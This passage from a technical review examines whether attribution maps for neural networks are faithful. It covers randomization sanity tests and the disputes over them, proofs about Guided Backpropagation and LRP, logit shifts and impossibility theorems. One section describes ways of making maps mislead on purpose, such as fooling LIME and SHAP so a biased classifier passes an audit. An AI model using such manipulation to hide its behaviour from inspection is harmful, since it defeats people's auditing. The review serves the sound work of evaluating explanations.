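Different attribution methods can also produce different maps of the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. As training went on, LRP maps assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel, while gradient maps assigned it none at any stage. Lapuschkin and colleagues count this in favour of LRP because its maps fit the networks' visible change of strategy, but a direct test would alter the tunnel and check whether the networks' choices changed.

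Nobody can tell from these publications how often maps miss a shortcut. Researchers have a reason to publish a map that exposes a shortcut, but they have nothing to report when both the maps and the people reading them miss one. The padding in the aeroplane pictures is a known miss only because the same group later found it another way. False alarms are also likely to go unpublished, such as when someone edits a highlighted region and finds that it doesn't matter. To estimate the rate of misses or false alarms, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know before they compute the maps.

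## Randomization tests of whether maps depend on the model

An attribution map can be evidence of what a network learned only if the map would have been different had the network learned something else. Researchers can check this without a known shortcut by comparing the network's maps with those of a second network that has certainly not learned the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea and found that some popular methods gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one.

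### The two tests

In the parameter test, the experimenter computes a map for a picture, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, computes the map again and measures how similar the two are. Adebayo and colleagues did this in a cascade, randomizing the output layer first and then each layer below it until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

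In the data test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on the result. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but on new pictures the networks did no better than guessing. If a method's maps depend on the relation between pictures and labels, they should differ between such a network and one trained on the true labels.

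They tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. They trained each of these on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The data test covered only these smaller networks.

They tested gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the input, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map to combine fine detail with a coarse location.

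They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the scores and one without. These compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of local edges. As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

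### Which maps changed

The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight in the network was random. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM maps did too, so they reported that gradients and Grad-CAM passed and that the two guided methods failed. But in their SSIM results on Inception v3, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did.

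The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. In the maps of a bird, its shape was still visible after several stages of randomization. SSIM and the rank correlation without signs also remained high, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The data test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit when the network had been trained on random labels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit's shape remained obvious. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst judging by eye could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

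They also tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have used the map to check whether the trained network relied on the right bones.

### Why an outline is persuasive

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output still looked strikingly like the maps of some attribution methods, particularly Guided Backpropagation. Because viewers already know which object the label refers to, they easily conclude that the network relied on it when they see its outline against a dark background. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias.

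An edge-like map can mislead someone looking for a shortcut. In a photograph of a horse with a copyright tag, it would trace the horse even if the classifier relied on the tag, and it would trace the tag's sharp-edged letters even if the classifier ignored them.

A very small network shows how edges can get into a map without any training. Suppose that the network slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is then

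$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the picture, the nine neighbouring positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, and the gradient takes a different value. The outline appears even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks. For Guided Backpropagation, they point to separate theoretical work indicating that it partly reconstructs the input picture.

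### Signs, zeros and brightness

The finding about integrated gradients had already caused a dispute. An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks gave visually and quantitatively similar maps. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, attributed the result to how the group had processed the maps.

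One cause was the black background of MNIST digits. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to every black pixel, whatever the network's weights, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most pixels automatically. If a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated positive numbers, the rank correlation is approximately

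$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 for $z = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $z = 0.8$, so the correlation can be near 1 with no agreement about the digit itself.

The scores are all positive only because the group had dropped the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as they randomized the network. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed this remaining correlation to the multiplier $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula for integrated gradients. With a black baseline, this multiplier is the pixel's brightness. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gave maps with an average correlation of 0.424.

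Sundararajan and Taly also objected to how the maps were displayed. Stretching every map to the full range of colours hides the sum of its scores, which has a definite meaning for integrated gradients because of completeness. That sum approached zero as the network became random. They argued only that the earlier paper had failed to show that the maps were untrustworthy, without claiming that the maps could be trusted, and they examined just one method and one dataset.

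*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared later and also reported the signed correlation, so the two groups no longer disagreed about that number. But signs do not help viewers whose heatmap omits them, or who mainly notice its shape. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the original, especially when much of the original is black.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, compared integrated gradients with a version that omits the multiplier and keeps only the average slope. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the full method. The researchers then tested BERT, a language model, after training it further to classify the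 sentiment of short texts. The median similarity fell to about zero with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the scores for these are added up to give one score per word, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel. Sentences also lack the outlines that can survive in maps of images.

The expected gradients that DeGrave and colleagues applied to chest X-rays contain the same kind of multiplier, so a white side marker could score highly partly because it is bright. When they swapped the markers, they measured the classifier's output directly, so that test does not have this weakness.

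### Tasks that an untrained network already suits

A map may also stay the same because it was right for both networks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, and a trained network should too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the similarity of such maps is not evidence about the method, and that ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, may cause the same problem.

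They stated the objection in causal terms. The task affects both the trained network and the pictures on which researchers test it, so it confounds the comparison. To measure how much the choice between a trained and a random network affects a map, one has to compare the maps within each task and average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

$S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. A method depends on the network if its maps for $M_t$ and $M'$ differ on any task that could have produced the picture. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only natural tasks.

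Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which an untrained network should go wrong. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps of complete digits for the trained and the random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. Each reached 99% accuracy. They also joined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. A network fine-tuned on the pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one.

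These example maps were judged by eye, but they are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that a failed test counts against a particular combination of method, network and task. That combination can be all that matters to someone checking a particular network, though. If the map of a bone X-ray looks the same with random weights, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, even if it happens to be correct.

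### What survives when the top layers are random

The cascade randomizes a network from the top down. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map should partly survive this. Several of them had helped invent LRP, which does poorly in the test. They began by noting that gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients did better than Guided Backpropagation when judged by SSIM after randomization, but worse when judged by an intervention on the pictures.

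Binder and colleagues tried that intervention on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with three convolutional networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each map, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Blurring the regions picked out by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the prediction considerably more than blurring those picked out by the gradient-based methods.

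Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by a factor that compares how the scores vary within them:

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so this factor nearly vanishes and SSIM with it. A method that printed fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after randomization may reflect noisiness as well as dependence on the weights. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, where gradient maps and noise had an SSIM of about 0.0003, illustrates the same property.

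The rest of the explanation concerns the network, which can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, still trained, and $g$ is the randomized upper layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after $g$ is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, a convolutional network, with five different sets of random weights. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stayed relevant.

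Inputs with high activations also usually still contribute more to a neuron after its weights are randomized, because random weights are as likely to be large for one input as for another. Binder and colleagues showed that if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations, the chance that the small ones outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%.

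Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomizing that layer may change little. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes before and after such a randomization were still clearly correlated. A map that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented the network, which had changed only partly.

Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a network should affect its maps. They recommend using the test only to check whether the maps change, not to rank methods by how much they change. Their case is strongest for partial randomization, because no trained features remain once every layer is random. Even then, the Guided Backpropagation map of the bone X-ray looked the same.

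### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions of the parameter test to address these objections. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture and compares the averages before and after randomization. It also starts randomizing from the input layer, so trained lower layers cannot pass their features upwards.

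Efficient MPRT does away with comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i.$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after randomization, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$ of a histogram with $B$ bins. If a map has 90% of its scores in one of two bins, and randomization spreads them evenly between the two, the entropy $\xi$ rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and $q$ is about 1.1. The reasoning is that a random network has a more disordered output, so a faithful map should become more disordered too.

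Smoothing made the gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The efficient version changed the rankings more and put Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. No method was best on every network and dataset. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a method that assigns scores at random, and in some settings it narrowly beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

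They also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether each gave stable results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Each revised test beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by less than the spread between repetitions. The revisions therefore improve on the original, but by too little to support fine rankings. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

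### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely use the parameter test when they introduce a new method, but its form varies. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity only after full randomization and omits SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) keeps the original cascade on VGG-16, and its maps lose the object's shape before its edges. This order is expected if the lower layers, which respond to edges, stay trained until late in the cascade.

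Several of the newer experiments use transformers, the design behind language models. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and processes them together. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces one called HiT. After randomization, its maps had little similarity to the originals, though the similarity was somewhat higher by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. *GeoXplain* (2026) describes randomizing all of Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model, with five sets of random weights in each of three forecasting cases. Integrated gradients and two other methods then gave almost uniform maps. This is clear evidence that the maps depend on the weights, but Efficient MPRT could count it as a failure because a completely uniform map has zero entropy.

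The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer produces its own map along with its prediction. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in each map was close to chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, it is about 0.96 for two unrelated maps whose scores each vary by about 20% around their average. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16, and SSIM was the measure that showed a change.

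| Map and network | Measures that show little change | Measures that show a clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Inception v3 (Adebayo and colleagues) | Rank correlation without signs, SSIM | Rank correlation with signs: falls to 0 |
| Built-in map, vision transformer (*qZACH-ViT*) | Cosine similarity: 0.963 | Overlap of top 10%: 0.109, against 0.10 by chance |
| SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, VGG-16 (*Hidden Monotonicity*) | Rank correlation: about 1.00; HOG: about 0.99 | SSIM: 0.45 to 0.56 |

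Researchers also use comparisons with random networks to test methods other than attribution maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, and it collects similar false positives from research on neural networks. One example is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which concerns methods for finding meaningful features in a network's activations. Another is interventions on activations, because some ways of analysing them can appear to explain a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is stronger than what the same analysis finds in a random network.

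### Why passing is not enough

A method can pass these tests and still be useless. Suppose a program uses a network's weights as the seed of a random number generator and colours each pixel with the next number. Any change to the weights produces a completely different map, so the method passes the parameter test. It also passes the data test, because training on shuffled labels leads to different weights. It would even rank among the best methods by SSIM, although its maps contain no information about which pixels matter. *GeoXplain* and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

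Serious methods can also pass the randomization test and still produce misleading maps. In the watermark example above, the score was $f(w,h) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-w) + 0.2h$, and the gradient at $w = 2$, $h = 1$ was 0 for the watermark and 0.2 for the horse, although the prediction depended mainly on the watermark. Suppose randomizing the weights changes the function to $1 + 0.6\,\text{ReLU}(1+0.5w) - 0.1h$. The gradient becomes 0.3 for the watermark and −0.1 for the horse. The map has changed and the order of the two features has reversed, so the gradient passes the test even though its map of the original model was misleading.

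The tests compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing useful. A method can tell these apart and still be unable to distinguish two accurate networks, one that relies on the horse and one that relies on the tag, which is what someone looking for a Clever Hans predictor needs. Yona and Greenfeld came closer to this comparison by using pictures of digits with added shapes and two accurate networks that had to rely on different objects. In the published examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network had to use, although it had failed the original tests.

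## Mathematical results on what an attribution can show

A randomization test can show that a map hardly depends on the network, but not why. For Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, the arithmetic of the backward pass explains it. Other proofs concern gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, whose maps do depend on the network, and establish what someone can conclude from those maps about how the network behaves.

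### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. A filter $w^{(i)}$ is active on a patch $y$ of the picture if $w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0$. The backward pass sends that patch the sum

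$$\sum_{i:\, w^{(i)}\cdot y > 0} h(V_i)\, w^{(i)},$$

where $V_i$ is the output weight for filter $i$ at that position. For the plain gradient, $h(V) = V$. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero, so $h(V) = \max(0, V)$.

Only active filters enter the sum, and all of them point to some extent in the direction of the patch. If the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $c$, and inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is

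$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Guided Backpropagation multiplies the filters by positive numbers or zero, so their sum still resembles the patch, and the patches together make up the picture. The plain gradient multiplies them by positive and negative numbers equally often, so they cancel and leave noise. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the picture, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

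Small filters make this easy. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A network with 70,000 neurons, each connected to every pixel, gave a worse copy of the picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The theorem covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues gave an approximate argument. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so the map recovers the picture except for patches without edges. In VGG-16, the neurons just above the convolutional layers all have nearly the same map under Guided Backpropagation, so the way the last layers combine them has little effect on the result. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map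 stayed almost the same, so it could not explain why the network gave either answer.

This is compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's finding that Guided Backpropagation sometimes highlights the object a network was trained to use. Training changes the convolutional filters, which determine the patches that remain.

### LRP rules that lose information from the later layers

LRP passes relevance down from one layer to the next by multiplying it by a matrix. Each column holds the shares that one neuron distributes among the neurons below it. One popular rule, LRP-α1β0, counts only positive contributions:

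$$Z^+_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \max(0, z_{i'j})}, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}.$$

The matrices have no negative entries, and each column adds up to 1. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The proof excludes a few cases, such as matrices that approach a matrix with two orthogonal columns. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any vector gives the same result up to an overall factor, which software removes when it displays a map.

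Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the top neurons stand for "cat" and "dog", the first column is the map for "cat" one layer down, and the second is the map for "dog". The values are 0.7 and 0.3 for "cat", and 0.4 and 0.6 for "dog". Each further layer multiplies the difference between the maps by 0.3. After four layers, the values are 0.575 and 0.425 for "cat", and 0.567 and 0.433 for "dog".

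The information that disappears is what someone needs to find a shortcut. The early layers of a network may respond to both the horse and the copyright tag, with the last layers determining which one affects the answer. Two networks that differed only in their last layers could then have the same map, even though one relied on the horse and the other on the tag.

Other LRP rules multiply the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative shares by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Negative entries can keep the columns apart. For example, a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere triples the difference between them at each layer. Whether this happens in a trained network has to be tested empirically. Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images, and measured how closely the results aligned.

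| Rule | Do later layers still affect the map? |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule (LRP-z), equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks | Yes |
| LRP-α1β0, and two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation | Hardly, by the theorem and in tests |
| LRP-α2β1 | Hardly, in tests |
| LRP-α5β4 | Partly on VGG-16, less on ResNet-50, but the maps are noisy |
| Composite LRP: LRP-z for the last layers, α1β0 or α2β1 for the convolutional layers | Only the coarse brightness of regions on VGG-16; hardly at all on ResNet-50 |
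| DeepLIFT | Yes |

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this feature, DeepLIFT's maps also converged, as the theory predicted.

They also compared maps of the same picture for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. The structural similarity between the two maps was close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In the dispute over randomization tests, Binder and colleagues argued that a faithful map should partly survive when the top layers are random, because the lower layers still filter the picture. That argument does not explain why a method should give nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" when the network is trained and the picture contains both.

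Affected maps can still be useful when low-level features are enough for the diagnosis, as Sixt and colleagues suggest is the case for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that such methods have helped find spurious correlations, and proposes reading their maps as the input information that the network uses instead of as a score for each pixel. On that reading, a bright tag shows that information about the tag gets through the lower layers, which is a good reason to erase the tag and see whether the model's output changes.

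### Adding the same function to every class score

Gradient maps have a different weakness. A classifier's raw class scores $S_c(x)$, called logits, can be any size, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_i e^{S_i(x)}}.$$

Many attribution methods explain a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a logit's gradient can be almost anything without any change in the predictions. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and it cancels:

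$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_i e^{S_i + g}} = \frac{e^g e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_i e^{S_i}} = p_c.$$

The gradient of each logit, however, becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ is arbitrary.

Suppose a classifier with the classes "horse" and "other" has logits $S_{\text{horse}} = 5w + h$ and $S_{\text{other}} = 0$, where $w$ is again the strength of a watermark and $h$ that of a horse shape. The gradient of the horse logit is 5 with respect to $w$ and 1 with respect to $h$, so the map reveals the shortcut. Adding $g = -5w$ to both logits changes them to $h$ and $-5w$. Their difference is still $5w + h$, so every probability stays the same, but the map for "horse" now gives the watermark a score of zero. Similarly, if a classifier relies only on the horse shape, adding $5w$ to both logits would make the map falsely indicate that it uses the watermark.

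An intervention has the same weakness if the experimenter records only the logit. In the altered classifier, deleting the watermark lowers the probability of "horse" but leaves the horse logit unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend using probabilities or accuracy to measure the effect of changing pixels. Log odds, which DeGrave and colleagues used when they swapped markers between X-rays, also avoid this problem because they depend only on the probabilities.

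In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a trained image network, by adding to every logit ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top-left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze", while Grad-CAM maps of the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas note that this was not a Clever Hans effect, since the network's answers depended on the corner no more than before. Further training would not remove the added term, because it does not affect the error that training reduces.

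Explaining the probability instead of the logit repairs this fault. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_i p_i \nabla S_i\Big).$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term in the brackets, and the second term subtracts it again because the probabilities sum to 1. Two networks with identical probabilities therefore have identical maps.

Other problems remain. When the network is confident, the gradient of the probability almost vanishes. With two classes, it is the gradient of the difference between the logits multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.00005 when one logit leads by 10. Small errors can then dominate the map. (Taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits avoids this, and $g$ cancels there as well.)

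Nearly identical networks can also have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss, the measure of error used in training. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by as much as 10. Switching to probabilities doesn't help either when the output is flat, as in the watermark example at the start, because the gradient still measures only the effect of a small change.

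These results do not explain why logit maps of ordinary networks so often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a logit also reflects how typical a picture is of its class, and that the map shows what would make it more typical. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with an extra term that brought the typicality implied by the logits closer to the data. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, but the new network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own at finding pixels that the ordinary network could lose without harm. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map can look convincing because it reflects what horses generally look like, which may have little to do with how the network distinguishes them from cows.

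### Misleading maps made on purpose

The added function $g$ is one case of a wider problem. Realistic pictures fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function whose values are fixed on that part can still have any slope in the directions that lead out of it.

For instance, if two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ are equal in every realistic picture, the functions $a$ and $a + 100(a-b)$ agree on all of them, but their gradients with respect to $(a, b)$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(101, -100)$. An intervention that changes only one of the pixels produces an unrealistic picture and shows the same large difference between the functions. Only a change that keeps the pixels equal shows that the functions behave alike on realistic pictures.

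Researchers have used this freedom to produce maps of their choice. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the input image almost invisibly, with hardly any effect on the network's output. In one case, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They also derived an upper bound on how far a map can shift in this way, and used it to design more robust maps. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) changed the network instead of the image, so that its maps were misleading but it lost little accuracy.

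LIME and SHAP can be fooled even though they query the model without using its gradients. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents a biased classifier whose bias neither method detected. Both methods rely on altered inputs, so an audit made up of artificial interventions can fail too. If a company submits its own model for inspection, an innocent-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the model is free of shortcuts. The map is better evidence when nobody involved had a reason to tamper with it.

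### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid the gradient's short-sightedness by comparing the input with a baseline. This has a cost that two functions of a single input make clear. One is $f_1(x) = x$. The other, $f_2$, rises from 0 with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with slope −2, so it equals 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients at $x = 1$ are

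$$\text{IG}(f_1) = 1, \qquad \text{IG}(f_2) = 2 \cdot 0.75 - 2 \cdot 0.25 = 1.$$

The scores are equal, but at $x = 1$ the slope of $f_1$ is 1 and the slope of $f_2$ is −2. Raising the input to 1.1 raises $f_1$ to 1.1 and lowers $f_2$ to 0.8. A positive score therefore doesn't show that more of the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way.

Two functions can also behave identically near $x = 1$ and get different scores. A function that equals 0.8 up to $x = 0.8$ and equals $x$ from there on behaves exactly like $f_1$ near $x = 1$, but its score is 0.2.

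Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised these examples. Their theorem applies to every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

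Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Suppose that someone wants to use a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when that feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. One might be "the output stays the same" and the other "the output rises". Let the specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first kind of behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then for any rule that uses only the attribution,

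$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin without computing any attribution gives a total of exactly 1.

The theorem assumes first that the feature can take values outside the range of interest and that the baseline includes some of them. This holds, for example, when the baseline is a black image and the question is about small changes to a bright pixel. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and the usual methods give correct answers for linear models.

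The proof relies on the model's behaviour being unconstrained outside the range. If the model depends only on this one feature, completeness and linearity force the score to equal the output at the input minus the average output on the baseline. Even with the behaviour near the input fixed, bending the function between the range and the baseline can give the score any value. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have the same score, as $f_1$ and $f_2$ do.

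These scores can still be meaningful despite the theorem. In the example, the score of 1 correctly describes what happens to both functions when the input goes to zero. The theorem doesn't cover that change because its first assumption puts the baseline outside the range. Integrated gradients could match the ablation in the watermark example for this reason, and because the features there contributed separately. A complete and linear method is at best suited to predicting the effect of deleting a watermark entirely, not of fading it slightly.

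Because a worst-case result may also have little bearing on the networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues add a result about averages and an experiment. For the functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and under a mild condition on the baseline, the score at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

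The image results have limited relevance to watermarks because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. A watermark covers many pixels, and an attribution map could show roughly where it is while ranking its pixels badly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved two positive results. The gradient answers the question perfectly if the change is small enough. For larger changes, one can simply query the model. Suppose that its output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output changes by at least $\epsilon$ somewhere within a range of length $\delta$, it must differ from the original over a stretch of about $2\epsilon/L$, or half that if the largest change is at the end of the range. Trying $n$ random values therefore detects the change with probability

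$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

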